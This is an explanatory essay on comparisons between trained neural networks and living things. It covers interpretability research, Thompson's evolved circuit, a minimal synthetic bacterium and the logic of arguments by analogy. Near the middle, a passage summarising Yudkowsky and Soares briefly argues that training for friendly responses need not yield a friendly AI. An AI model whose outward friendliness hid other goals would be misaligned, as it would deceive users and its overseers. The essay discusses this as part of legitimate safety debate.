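# Biological analogies in the study of opaque AI systems

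## What is being compared with what?

Researchers often compare modern AI systems with living things. Engineers can train a system such as ChatGPT to work, but they mostly cannot explain how it works. Biologists face a similar problem with the cell, which no person designed and which they can understand only through observation and experiment. The comparison may be with organisms, brains, evolution, or complex systems in general.

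### Training

A neural network is a large mathematical function. It takes in numbers that encode a sentence or an image, passes them through layers of simple units, and outputs a prediction. Engineers call the units "neurons" because they loosely resemble nerve cells. The strength of each connection between two units is a number called a weight. The largest version of GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion weights.

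Nobody chooses the values of a network's parameters. They start out essentially random, so the network predicts badly at first. *Large language models, explained with a minimum of math and jargon*, by Lee and Trott, gives the example of the input "I like my coffee with cream and", which should be followed by "sugar". An untrained network assigns almost equal probability to each of the 50,257 words and word pieces it can produce, so "sugar" gets a probability of about one in fifty thousand. The training program measures how bad the prediction is with a single number, called the error or loss. This is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right word. Here the loss is about 10.8. It would be 0.69 if the network had given "sugar" a probability of one half, and zero if it had given it a probability of one.

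Next comes the adjustment. For each weight $w$, calculus gives the slope of the error $L$, that is, how fast the error would rise if that one weight rose slightly. The program then moves the weight a small step the other way:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. This is gradient descent, and backpropagation is the algorithm that works out all the slopes in one backward sweep through the network. Lee and Trott liken it to finding the right temperature in an unfamiliar shower: turn the knob, feel the water, turn it back a little. In the network there are billions of valves, and the program adjusts them over and over as it works through hundreds of billions of words.

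Pre-training, the first stage, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment that grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. In post-training, developers train the model further on selected examples and reward the outputs they want. The result is a learned system, a program whose behaviour comes from numbers set during training rather than from rules written by a person.

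Sorting a list shows the difference. A programmer can write the instructions in a few lines: find the smallest number remaining, move it to the end of a new list, and repeat until none remain. The programmer can say what would go wrong without each line, and can prove that the procedure works on a list of any length.

Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, trained a very small transformer to do the same task from examples. Transformers are the type of network behind today's language models. The network saw sequences such as 8, 3, 5, a separator, then 3, 5, 8, and only its predictions after the separator counted towards the error. The full-sized lists held ten different numbers between 0 and 50. The network had two "attention heads", components that select which earlier items in a sequence to draw on, with about 37,000 weights between them. It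 learned to sort within roughly the first hundred training steps, while both heads still handled overlapping ranges of numbers. Later the heads divided the range, each handling its own parts of it, although the training code did not specify any such division.

Networks trained on the same examples can also learn different procedures. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers to sort lists of sixteen numbers. They used the same data in the same order and varied only the random starting weights. The networks they compared all had perfect measured accuracy. The researchers then removed (ablated) the second attention layer from each one. Some networks still sorted perfectly, while the rest got practically every list wrong, so the networks had learned at least two different methods.

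Networks trained to sort lists could also sort lists much longer than any in training if they relied on both layers, but not if they relied on only one. The one-layer method failed even on short lists when they were shuffled runs of consecutive integers, which random sampling almost never produces. Both kinds of network would have passed an ordinary accuracy test. Sorting is an easy case because everybody knows what a correct sorting procedure looks like, whereas nobody has a comparable specification for writing a letter of condolence or debugging a web page.

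### Known, unknown and secret

It is an exaggeration to say that nobody knows how language models work. In *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?*, the cognitive scientist Sean Trott separates what people know about these models from what they don't. People know the architecture, the training procedure and the objective, which in pre-training is to predict the next word. For some openly released models, they also know the training data. When the weights are public, anyone can follow the exact arithmetic that turns an input into a prediction.

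In Trott's account, it is unknown which abilities will form and why, and how the weights produce the behaviour. Training on next-word prediction also yields sensitivity to grammar, to whether an event is plausible, and even to what a character in a story knows, but engineers have no theory for predicting which of these to expect. From here on, opacity means having every number in a system available and still not knowing how the system produces its behaviour. Trott contrasts such systems with a toaster oven. Most people cannot explain how one works, but they rightly assume that somebody can.

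Not every specialist accepts that there is a gap. Trott reports that a reviewer of one of his manuscripts thought further work on the mechanisms was unnecessary because researchers already more or less know how transformers work. But in the sorting experiments, Gatmiry and colleagues knew the architecture and the arithmetic completely and still had to remove a layer to find out which method a given network used. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) also notes that work on mechanisms has mostly described what networks learn, leaving open how and why those mechanisms form.

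Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, argue that a complete description of a trained network explains little because it is so long. Fewer than a hundred lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students understand those lines, but the trained network has millions of weights. Three rules are enough for perfect play at tic-tac-toe. Nobody has found a compact set of rules for playing the board game Go well, and a network that does so has to store something as long as those rules would be. Recognising objects likewise depends mostly on many particular facts about the world, such as that balloons are rubber or foil and that children hold them, which no formula compresses.

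This argument is persuasive about the knowledge in a network but less so about its machinery, since a huge encyclopaedia can have a simple index. Lillicrap and Kording themselves acknowledge that someone may still find an intermediate language for describing trained networks.

Opacity is also distinct from commercial secrecy, though the two are easy to confuse. OpenAI does not publish the weights of the models behind ChatGPT or the full details of their training, so outsiders lack information that, as Trott notes, the company's employees presumably have. Publishing this information would end the secrecy but not the opacity, because the employees cannot derive an explanation from the weights either. In a passage that Computer Weekly quoted, the safety report describes the emergence of new capabilities as often difficult to predict "even for developers".

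### The biology

A cell is a membrane-bound compartment in which many kinds of molecule react with one another. Proteins carry out most of its functions. The genome is the organism's complete DNA, a long sequence written in four chemical letters. Some stretches of it, called genes, specify proteins. Almost every cell in a human body carries the same genome, but a nerve cell and a liver cell are very different because they use different genes. Gene regulation is the control of which genes a cell uses and how much. Some proteins bind to particular stretches of DNA and increase or decrease the activity of nearby genes. Since genes also specify these proteins, genes in effect regulate one another in a large, tangled network.

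Development is the process by which a fertilised egg becomes a body. *The Genomic Code* (Mitchell and Cheney, 2024) explains that the genome biases a great many chemical interactions so that, together, they tend to produce a body of the right kind. The genome is not a blueprint, because its parts do not correspond to parts of the body, and it does not contain enough information to specify the position and type of every cell. Genetically identical animals in nearly identical surroundings still turn out somewhat different.

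Natural selection explains where the genomes came from. Copying errors make organisms differ, and the genes of variants that leave more offspring become more common. Over enough generations, this produces eyes and immune systems without a designer.

Biology also has an example of an opaque system that people assembled. JCVI-syn3.0 is a bacterium with a synthetic genome, which researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute cut down to little more than the genes it needs to grow at a reasonable rate in the laboratory. The genome encodes 438 proteins, and its full sequence is known. Yet Mushegian, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026) report in *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0, an engineered derivative of Mycoplasma mycoides* that about 15% of its genes have no known function, and they could predict a molecular function for only about a quarter of those. The parallel with a language model is closer than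 most, though the researchers pared down a genome that had already evolved, whereas training a language model starts from random weights.

### Parts and wholes

Cells and economies are both complex systems, meaning that they have many interacting parts and their overall behaviour is hard to derive from the individual parts. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, adds snowflakes and brain development as examples of things that people understand in principle but not in detail. The related term "emergence" refers to behaviour or structure that a whole has but its parts lack, though there are competing, stricter definitions.

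Interpretability research studies what happens inside trained networks. Its mechanistic branch tries to identify a network's parts and the causal steps between them. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes that branch as treating a network as a complex system made up of many mechanisms. The parts it looks for are features, which are patterns of activity that stand for something, such as the state of Texas. A circuit is a set of connected features that together carry out a computation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked an Anthropic model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They traced a circuit in which features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to yield Austin. When they suppressed the Texas features and switched on those for California, the model answered Sacramento.

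Features seldom correspond to single neurons. In what is called superposition, a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by using overlapping combinations of neurons, much as a piano with 88 keys can play far more than 88 chords. Each neuron belongs to many combinations, so someone examining one neuron at a time will see it respond to unrelated things.

### The pairings

When we argue by analogy, we start from properties that a familiar thing, the source, shares with a less familiar one, the target, and infer that the target has some further property of the source. For example, organisms and neural networks both have intricate mechanisms that no one designed, produced by evolution in one case and training in the other. Biologists had to open organisms up to understand them, so, the argument goes, researchers will have to open networks up too. The strength of this argument depends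 on the link between the shared property and the inferred one. Many differences between organisms and networks don't affect that link, such as the fact that networks contain no water. But it may well matter that a researcher can read every weight in a network exactly, if biologists dissected animals partly because they had no such access.

Trott applies this kind of scrutiny to the slogan that language models are "grown, not made", which compares training a model to gardening. An engineer chooses the data, architecture and objective but does not place the circuits, much as a gardener chooses the seed, soil and light but does not place the leaves. The slogan therefore conveys both human authorship and limited control. A comparison with dark matter, which people also understand poorly, would not convey authorship because people do not produce it. Trott's reservation is that the slogan does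 not specify what engineers fail to understand, or why, and he now prefers to state that literally.

Most of the other pairings in use appear in *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021) by the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, who offered them as speculation to take "with a big grain of salt". Lindsey and colleagues added the comparison between features and cells, and warned against taking it too literally.

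| In the network (target) | In biology (source) | Similarity | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Evolution | A simple process, repeated many times, yields intricate mechanisms | Selection sorts chance variants in a population; gradient descent calculates a correction for each weight of one network |
| Training | Growth | People set the conditions and not the resulting structure | A seed carries an inherited genome; a network usually starts from random weights |
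| Weights | DNA | A long stored code that shapes behaviour and is hard to read | DNA acts by way of a developing body; weights enter the computation directly |
| Features | Cells | Possible building blocks of larger structures | A cell has a clear boundary; researchers still dispute what counts as a feature |
| Interpretability | Anatomy | Description of internal structure by looking inside | Researchers can copy a network and read or alter any weight |

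These rows are not consistent with one another. Olah compares weights to DNA in one place and, with a question mark, to the body in another, and features appear both as genes and as species in an ecosystem. Other writers disagree about what training corresponds to. *Nothing makes sense in deep learning, except in the light of evolution* (2022) compares the weights to the developing body and backpropagation to the way that body adapts during its life. *The curious case of developmental BERTology* (2020) compares weights to the strengths of connections between nerve cells, and training to experience. In this analogy, the genetic inheritance consists of the architecture and, to a large degree, the way engineers set the starting weights, along with some other settings. Mitchell and Cheney reverse the analogy, with the neural network as the source and the genome as the target.

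The choice of analogy affects what researchers try to understand. If a model's weights are like DNA, they are an unreadable genome, and the natural project is to decode them. If training is like one individual's lifetime, the weights are the result of experience, and the genome's counterpart is the architecture and the short training program, which engineers can already read. Lillicrap and Kording reason in this second way, so they advise neuroscientists to spend less effort on the connections in an adult brain and more on the rules by which brains learn.

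## Who has made the comparison, and for what purpose?

Alan Turing also treated a machine's design as the counterpart of the genome, and what the machine learns as separate. Turing (1950) wanted a computer that could hold a written conversation well enough to pass for a person. He guessed that the program would need at most about a billion binary digits. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working at his pace would need fifty years if they discarded nothing. He proposed instead to write a much simpler program, resembling a child's mind, and to educate it.

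Turing did not expect anyone to find a good "child machine" at the first attempt, so he compared the search for one to evolution. The structure of the child machine corresponds to hereditary material, changes in that structure to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection. He hoped this process would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who traced the cause of a weakness could probably think of a change to fix it.

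Turing expected the teacher of a learning machine to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though able to predict its behaviour to some extent. In ordinary computing, the programmer tries to keep a clear mental picture of the machine's state at every moment. Turing used this contrast to answer an objection that goes back to the nineteenth-century mathematician Ada Lovelace, that a machine can only do what we know how to order it to do. Opacity therefore supported his proposal. But he also hoped to trace weaknesses to their causes, which a teacher who cannot follow what happens inside the machine will often be unable to do.

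Even a small program that does not learn can baffle an observer. Turing set up a program on the Manchester computer that used only 1,000 units of storage and answered any sixteen-figure number with another. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict its reply to an untried number.

Twenty-five years later, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, called the programmed machine "the organism we study" in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*. They were accepting the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, and wanted to establish what kind of science computing is. They called it an empirical science, in which every new machine or program is an experiment. People build it to find something out, and they learn the answer by watching it run and analysing it.

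Newell and Simon thought computing was empirical even though its machines and programs are readable. They denied that these are black boxes, because people designed them and can open them up and relate their structure to their behaviour. If a theorem-proving program got lost among too many possible steps, they saw no need to build a hundred copies and collect statistics, because reading the program alongside a few runs would reveal the flaw. Reading was not enough to understand the sorting networks of Gatmiry and colleagues. Researchers today usually argue that AI must be studied empirically because its systems are not readable.

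Newell and Simon also used biology as a precedent for a hypothesis of their own. They observed that sciences often rest on short, rather vague general statements, such as the doctrine that the cell is the basic building block of all living things. That doctrine transformed biology although it originally specified almost nothing about the inside of a cell. (Newell and Simon themselves gave every cell a nucleus, which bacteria lack.) The germ theory of disease has many exceptions, but doctors can use it to decide what kind of cause to look for. Newell and Simon proposed a similar statement about intelligence: a machine that builds and transforms structures made of symbols has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action.

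The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg considered an observer who cannot open the machine. His book *Vehicles* (1984) describes imaginary carts whose light sensors drive their motors. If each sensor drives the motor on its own side, the cart turns away from a lamp, and if the wires cross, it charges at the lamp. Someone who sees only the movements may credit the cart with fear or aggression and guess at a mechanism far more complicated than two wires. Braitenberg called this the law of uphill analysis and downhill invention. Language models differ from his carts in that even their developers do not know the mechanism behind the behavior.

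### A natural science of networks

The current use of the comparison owes most to a group then at OpenAI. Most interpretability researchers at the time looked for simple explanations of a whole network's behaviour. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) instead proposed spending thousands of hours on the individual neurons and weights of a single image-recognition network, InceptionV1. They took the microscope as their precedent, arguing that it not only made zoology more precise but also revealed cells, which gave biologists a new kind of object to study.

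Like Newell and Simon, Olah and colleagues took the cell doctrine as a model for bold, short claims. In 1839 Theodor Schwann claimed that the cell is the basic unit of living things, that each cell is a distinct entity and a building block of the organism, and that cells form much as crystals do. He was badly wrong about the last. Olah and colleagues saw value in stating strong claims even at that risk, and they made three about neural networks: features are the fundamental units, weights connect features into circuits, and similar features and circuits form in different networks. They called the third claim universality and admitted they had only anecdotal evidence for it.

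Olah and colleagues also needed a way to tell good work from bad. Drawing on the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, they described interpretability as a field without a paradigm, whose members do not agree on what to study, how to study it or how to judge the results. Some researchers wanted a benchmark to score interpretability methods, and others wanted to test whether explanations help users. Both approaches measure whether a method is useful, but Olah and colleagues thought researchers should also ask whether its findings are true. They proposed treating a network as a natural scientist might treat an organism, by making claims about it that an experiment could refute. For example, anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights.

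Olah and colleagues' main example was a family of neurons that respond to curves, for which they gave seven kinds of evidence. Three came from the study of vision in animals, including a check that each neuron stops responding as the curve rotates away from its preferred angle while its neighbour starts to respond. For the most demanding test, which did not come from that field, they set all the weights of a new curve detector by hand, following their own account of how the circuit works, and the result behaved much like the original. Biologists can rarely test an explanation by building the organ from scratch. Olah and colleagues conceded that their approach is narrow, because a claim about curve detectors is little help in predicting what the whole network will do. They hoped that, with enough effort, researchers could break statements about behaviour down into statements about circuits.

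The comparison also served to reassure. Olah and colleagues sensed that some of their peers worried other scientists found the work too qualitative to take seriously. They replied that microscopes had languished for about fifty years before Robert Hooke published his drawings, and that the discovery of cells was itself a qualitative result. This fairly answers anyone who thinks science must begin with measurement, but they chose the precedent with hindsight. Percival Lowell also had a good instrument, a telescope, and he drew canals on Mars that did not exist. Even in Hooke's case progress was slow, since his book appeared in 1665, 174 years before Schwann's cell theory.

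In his 2021 note, Olah wrote that analogies with physics encourage researchers to look at the big picture, while analogies with biology lead them to focus on the details. He wanted the analogies to generate ideas, and some do this much better than others.

The most developed comparison is with gene regulation, where biologists look for motifs, which are small, recurring patterns of connection. In a motif called a toggle switch, two genes suppress each other, so usually only one is active. Olah found something similar in InceptionV1, where the pathways for left-facing and right-facing dog heads inhibit each other over several layers. Another motif is a set of neurons that detect the same feature at different angles, using rotated copies of the same weights. Recognising this motif can make the circuits of early vision as much as fifty times simpler. But many of the biologists' standard methods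 assume that each gene interacts with few others. Neural networks usually have far denser connections, so researchers cannot simply apply those methods to them.

Olah drew less from his comparison of neurons with genes. A pleiotropic gene has several unrelated effects on an organism, much as one "polysemantic" neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. He thought each phenomenon might hold lessons about the other, but he did not name any.

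In another passage he imagined a model as an ecosystem whose features are species competing for niches. He guessed that if two circuits compute much the same thing, training favours the better one and another circuit eventually takes over the weaker one's neurons. This guess raises questions that researchers can check, such as whether larger models contain a greater variety of features or just bigger circuits. The puzzle he had in mind was that language models' average performance improved smoothly as they grew, but basic arithmetic seemed to arrive suddenly at about ten billion weights, perhaps because one internal strategy had displaced another.

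Olah likened universality to bats and dolphins evolving echolocation independently, but noted that echolocation is an ability, whereas a feature is an internal part. Two lineages evolving the same chemical would be a closer match. Trained models can also pick up a new task from a few examples in their input, which he likened to adaptation within a lifetime, such as an immune system learning to fight a new infection.

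Every image network Olah had studied contained neurons that detect a boundary between coarse and fine patterns, and some of the largest seemed to split these into more specialised versions. He tried comparing this to a family tree of species, an ecosystem with more niches, and the duplication of a whole genome, which leaves spare copies of genes free to change, but found no good match. Olah described himself as a lay person in biology who had relied heavily on popular books for the evolutionary part, and said he might not stand by the note after more thought.

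Lindsey and colleagues put "biology" in the title of their 2025 paper and used the comparison to defend how they presented their evidence. Their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases in the paper come from those successes. That would be a poor result in an engineering test, but they offered the cases as proof that particular mechanisms exist. They argued that such a method, like a microscope, is best judged by what it discovers, and added that descriptive work had paved the way for many conceptual breakthroughs in biology.

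Lindsey and colleagues kept to the standard of 2020, since they checked their hypotheses by intervening in the original model. But they checked only the mechanisms that their method found, and they called their cases a biased sample.

They were cautious about comparing features to cells because the idea of a feature was still changing as the tools improved. If a unit changes with the tools, it may be partly a product of them. But biologists' idea of the cell changed too. Hooke saw the empty walls of dead cells when he examined cork.

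### Recruits, warnings and slogans

In April 2025 Amodei addressed people outside the field, who he said are often "surprised and alarmed" to hear that developers do not understand their own systems. He compared training to growing a plant or a bacterial colony, and credited Olah with saying that AI systems are "grown more than they are built". He also wanted developers to scan a model as a doctor scans a patient, diagnose the fault, treat it with further training and scan again.

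He also urged others to join the field, particularly neuroscientists, because data are much easier to collect from artificial networks than from brains. He asked governments to make companies disclose their safety practices, and to restrict chip exports to China so that interpretability research would have more time. These requests rest on his forecasts that extremely powerful AI might arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and that a reliable "MRI for AI" might take five to ten years. The comparison with a plant would not justify the requests on its own.

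The plant comparison even weakens his claim that such a lack of understanding is "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". People bred crops and brewed beer for thousands of years without knowing how heredity or fermentation worked. Schwann, the cell theorist, was among those who showed in the 1830s that yeast is alive. The new part may be that people understand so little about a machine even though they have a record of every number in it.

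Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used the comparison as a warning. The second chapter of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) is titled "Grown, Not Crafted", and in their online notes to it they reject the idea that AI is "just another machine". AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* recounts their example of DNA. Biologists know a lot about cells and can link certain genes to certain traits, but they would struggle to predict from a person's DNA how that person would behave in a wide range of conditions. Engineers know even less about how a model's weights relate to its behaviour.

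This is sound as a point about reading the code. But it leaves out that engineers can run a model on as many inputs as they like, which nobody can do with a person, though no set of tests covers every situation the model will encounter. For readers who think opacity would not matter as long as training produced friendly behaviour, the book uses a separate analogy with evolution to argue that selecting for friendly responses need not produce a friendly AI.

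Amodei would accept nearly everything in the DNA passage. But he thinks that nobody can stop the technology and that interpretability has a real chance of maturing in time, while Yudkowsky and Soares want nobody to build superhuman AI. Both sides accept that AI is grown, so the comparison gives no reason to prefer either position.

Will Douglas Heaven made the comparison for general readers in "The new biologists", an article in MIT Technology Review's January/February 2026 issue, *10 Breakthrough Technologies*. He began by explaining that a model with 200 billion weights, printed in 14-point type, would cover 46 square miles, roughly the area of San Francisco. He wrote that researchers study these models as if they were "city-size xenomorphs", and compared training to making a tree grow in a certain shape without controlling the exact path of its branches. Josh Batson of Anthropic, who worked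 on the 2025 biology paper, told him that models are grown or evolved, and that the analysis is "not like math or physics".

Heaven attributed the weights to "a learning algorithm that is itself too complicated to follow", but the algorithm, gradient descent, is simple. Nobody can follow the accumulated effect of its steps. The error is important because it leaves out the point of comparing training with evolution.

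The article also reported doubts about the approach. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind told Heaven that the hope of fully explaining these models had faded, though he thought partial understanding could still be very useful. To explain why a chatbot contradicts itself, Batson compared it to a book rather than an organism. If page five praises pizza and page 17 praises pasta, he said, it makes no sense to ask what the book really thinks. An organism would have been a poor comparison there, because people expect an animal to behave as a single individual. Heaven, who had called the model a monster a few paragraphs earlier, ended by hoping that a little clarity would dispel "boogeyman myths".

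TechSpot's *AI researchers are now studying LLMs as if they were living organisms* later repeated the image of the printed city and presented the approach as one researchers were just beginning to try, almost six years after *Zoom In*. Campaigners use a shorter version of the comparison. In *AI Is Grown, Not Built*, Twyman recommends using the title phrase with the public and lawmakers, who he says will stop listening if they hear about alignment or weights. He suggests talking about something growing in a lab and also about the crops in his uncle's backyard, though these would give a lawmaker very different ideas of the danger.

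## Does it follow from the comparison that AI must be studied empirically?

Many of the people who compare networks with organisms draw a conclusion about method: researchers should study networks as biologists study animals, by observation and experiment. Written out in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. A simple rule, applied a great many times, produced living things. Another simple rule, applied a great many times, produces trained networks.
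2. Neither rule specifies the mechanisms it leads to.
3. Biologists could not deduce the mechanisms of living things from the rule, so they had to observe them.
4. Researchers will therefore have to observe the mechanisms of networks as well.

An argument by analogy cannot prove its conclusion. It can make the conclusion more likely or show that it is worth testing, but many analogies do neither. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) reviews attempts to distinguish good analogies from bad ones. In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse proposed listing the features of the source and the target in two columns, with similar features side by side and causal relations running down each column. She required observable similarities, a causal link in the source between the shared features and the feature to be inferred, and no known difference in the target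 that would break that link. Physicists once reasoned about heat as if it were a fluid. By Hesse's standard, they had to stop when they learned that the total amount of heat can change, because the theory of fluid flow assumes that the amount of fluid stays constant.

The philosopher Paul Bartha thinks Hesse's requirements are slightly too strict. In 1749, Benjamin Franklin predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning, because lightning resembled laboratory electricity in twelve other respects. He ended his list with "Let the experiment be made." His prediction was correct, although he knew of no cause that connected the twelve similarities with the thirteenth. Bartha keeps two tests. For "prior association", there must be a clear connection in the source between the shared features and the inferred one. For "potential for generalization", there must be reason to think the same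 kind of connection could hold in the target, and no critical difference between source and target that would prevent it.

Counting the similarities between two things is not enough to show that a further fact about one also holds for the other. The relation "has the same colour as" between swans follows the same logical rules as "has the same length as" between lines. Swans of the same colour tend to gather in groups, but this is no reason to expect lines of equal length to do so.

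Networks and organisms both arise from repeating a simple rule, but by Bartha's tests this similarity gives little reason to think that networks must be studied empirically. One can find the square root of 2, for example, by starting with 1 and repeatedly replacing the guess $x$ with the average of $x$ and $2/x$. The guesses run 1, 1.5, 1.4167, 1.4142, and anyone who knows some algebra can prove, without calculating any of them, that they approach the square root of 2. Repetition alone therefore does not explain why biologists had to study organisms empirically.

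The claim that the rule does not specify the mechanisms is stronger, but it depends on what "specify" means. The training program, the data, the order of the examples and the starting weights together specify the final weights, apart from small rounding effects. But the only known way to get the final weights from these inputs is to run the training, and that still leaves the weights unexplained. In the sorting networks of Gatmiry and colleagues, different random starting weights were enough to produce a different sorting method.

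Biologists may have had to observe cells for several reasons. They had no plans to consult, because nobody planned the cell's mechanisms. But they also lacked a record of how the cell evolved, could not see most of its parts, and did not know the chemistry. If those other obstacles were the reason, the argument fails for networks, because engineers can log the training and read every weight. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018) noted in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* that such full access had still not produced a theory of how networks work. Looking at cases in which some of the possible causes are missing helps to separate them.

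### An evolved circuit

*An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes a circuit that nobody planned and that has nothing alive in it. Thompson used a chip that a computer can rewire by writing to the chip's memory. The circuit could use a block of 100 of the chip's 4,096 logic cells. A string of 1,800 bits determined what each of these 100 cells computed and which neighbours it was connected to.

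The circuit had to distinguish a tone of 1,000 cycles per second from one of 10,000, ideally by holding its output at five volts for one and at zero for the other. This would have been trivial with a clock, but Thompson provided no clock and no components outside the chip. Each cell reacts in less than five billionths of a second, so one cycle of the slower tone lasts at least 200,000 times as long as a cell's reaction, and many people thought the task was impossible.

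Thompson began with fifty random bit strings. A computer loaded each one onto the real chip, played it ten half-second tones, and scored it by how much its average output differed between the two frequencies. The best string went unchanged into the next generation. To make the other 49, the program favoured high scorers as parents, often combined two of them, and flipped an average of 2.7 bits per string. The winner of the first generation put out a constant five volts regardless of the input, and its score was above zero only because of noise. By generation 3,500 the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope, and the last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100. The run took two to three weeks, during which Thompson worked on something else.

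Thompson then had a complete wiring diagram but did not know how the circuit worked. He crossed out everything with no path to the output, which left about half of the circuit. Next, a program held cells constant one after another, much as a geneticist knocks out genes, and kept each change that did no harm. In a few cases the harm was so slight that Thompson had to watch the oscilloscope for several minutes to notice it. The circuit needed 32 cells. Some of these had no connection that could affect the output, yet holding one of them constant badly damaged performance. Thompson suspected that they acted on their neighbours through the power supply or through electromagnetic coupling.

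He also explained why designed circuits are easier to follow. Engineers break a system into parts they can understand one at a time, restrict how the parts interact, and repeat this at larger and larger scales, because otherwise they could not finish the design. Thompson's search scored only the output, so nothing in it favoured separate parts or simple interactions.

This is the connection Bartha's first test requires, and it doesn't depend on the system being alive. It seems to hold for networks too, since ordinary training rewards good predictions rather than well-organized parts, although engineers impose some order when they choose the layers.

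Thompson's case has two weaknesses as evidence about neural networks, however. His diagram left out some of the physics, so perhaps he needed experiments only because the diagram was incomplete. A neural network has no equivalent of stray coupling, because one weight can affect another's contribution only through the written calculation. His search also imitated natural selection, while gradient descent calculates its corrections. The sorting networks have neither problem, and researchers still needed an experiment to tell their methods apart.

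### A genome that people wrote

The makers of JCVI-syn3.0, a bacterium with a pared-down synthetic genome, chose its genes by experiment, so they could write out the complete genome without knowing what it does. As Mushegian and colleagues recount, the makers began with a synthetic copy of a natural genome, which had 901 genes. They broke genes at random by inserting pieces of DNA, recorded which breaks the bacterium survived, and used the results to design smaller genomes. The final one has 473 genes, including 35 that specify RNA rather than proteins. The cell divides in about three hours, compared with one hour for its wild ancestor.

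When the makers published the genome in 2016, they could not give a specific function for 149 of its 473 genes, or about 31%. *Environmental conditions shape the nature of a minimal bacterial genome* (2019) splits the 149 into 84 genes whose function the makers had a general idea of, such as that the product binds to DNA, and 65 for which they had no such idea. *Essential metabolism for a minimal cell* (Breuer, Earnest and colleagues, 2019) reports that 79 genes could not be placed in even a broad category, probably because it counts by a gene's role in the cell rather than its chemistry.

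Ten years later the number is smaller. Mushegian and colleagues started from 56 proteins whose database entries still gave no clue to their function, so their result should be compared with the 65, not the 149. They found informative similarities to known proteins for 16 of the 56, which leaves 40. These matches are computer predictions that still need laboratory tests, and some of them raise new questions. Two genes that the cell cannot do without resemble genes for bacterial toxins, but the parts that would make the toxins work have changed, so the proteins are probably inactive. The cell may need these stretches of DNA for their effect on neighbouring genes, although that explanation seems to fit only one of the two.

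A complete DNA sequence is not enough to understand a cell, but this doesn't establish that cells are opaque because nobody planned them. They may also be hard to understand because their parts are tiny and the sequence leaves out the chemistry that makes it work. A hand-written computer program is a useful contrast. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, on the If Anyone Builds It website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, gives the example of the chess program Deep Blue, in which anyone can inspect a piece of the code and see how it relates to the rest.

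### Does the argument need biology?

The philosopher John Norton denies that resemblance ever justifies the conclusion of an argument by analogy. In 1610 Galileo reported points of light on the dark part of the moon, just ahead of the advancing sunlight, and concluded that the moon has mountains. On Norton's account, a fact about light justified this conclusion, namely that it strikes peaks before valleys on the moon just as it does on the earth.

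If Norton is right, the case for experiments on networks rests on the general fact that searches selecting only for results tend to produce mechanisms nobody can simply read. Cells, Thompson's circuit and trained networks would all be instances of this, and researchers could cite the sorting networks directly without mentioning cells. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Norton's theory offers little help when nobody yet knows the underlying fact. Turing was roughly in that position in 1950, when he had no large learning machine to examine. Researchers now have many, so the analogy matters less as evidence and more as a source of ideas about what to try.

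An analogy can also mislead a research programme for years. In the nineteenth century, some physicists thought of atoms as tuning forks and searched for regular patterns, like those of musical overtones, in the light that atoms give off. Quantum theory later explained this light in an entirely different way. Still, the physicists had measured real light, and their analogy did not prevent others from finding the right theory.

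### The recipe instead of the result

Lillicrap and Kording accept that a trained network is opaque but doubt that dissecting it is the best response. They argue that, for now, people understand a network best through its objective, architecture and learning rule. Knowing these lets someone build variants for other tasks and predict the effect of some changes, while the finished weights alone are of little use beyond the task the network already performs.

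Lillicrap and Kording do not think a better summary of the weights is close at hand. AlexNet, a network for recognising objects in photographs, has 60 million weights, and they report that researchers could not readily compress networks for the same task below about 100,000 adjustable numbers. A person could read 100,000 numbers aloud in a few days and still not understand the network. In 2019, they thought that methods such as removing units or searching for inputs that fool a network had not yielded enough understanding to help engineers improve one. They also suggested looking for a proof that understanding a network trained on a complex task is impossible.

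This is a good reply to anyone who thinks dissection is the only route to understanding, but it is less useful to someone who needs to know about one particular model. The sorting networks shared an objective, an architecture and a learning rule, and the researchers could not tell from these which networks would fail on longer lists. The If Anyone Builds It note similarly objects that knowing a language model's architecture "doesn't even begin to tell us" what its various weights do.

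People who know how a network is trained can also be surprised by how it learns. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes "grokking", which a researcher discovered after forgetting to stop a training run before going on vacation. For a long time the network seemed only to have memorised its examples, then it abruptly began to get new ones right. The network's internal complexity typically falls at this point, which suggests that it has replaced a long list of answers with a shorter method. So some networks do contain something more compact than their weights suggest. This counts against Lillicrap and Kording's pessimism, although the early experiments used small networks and simple tasks such as arithmetic. Their advice to study learning still holds, but following it means doing experiments, since nobody deduced grokking from the learning rule.

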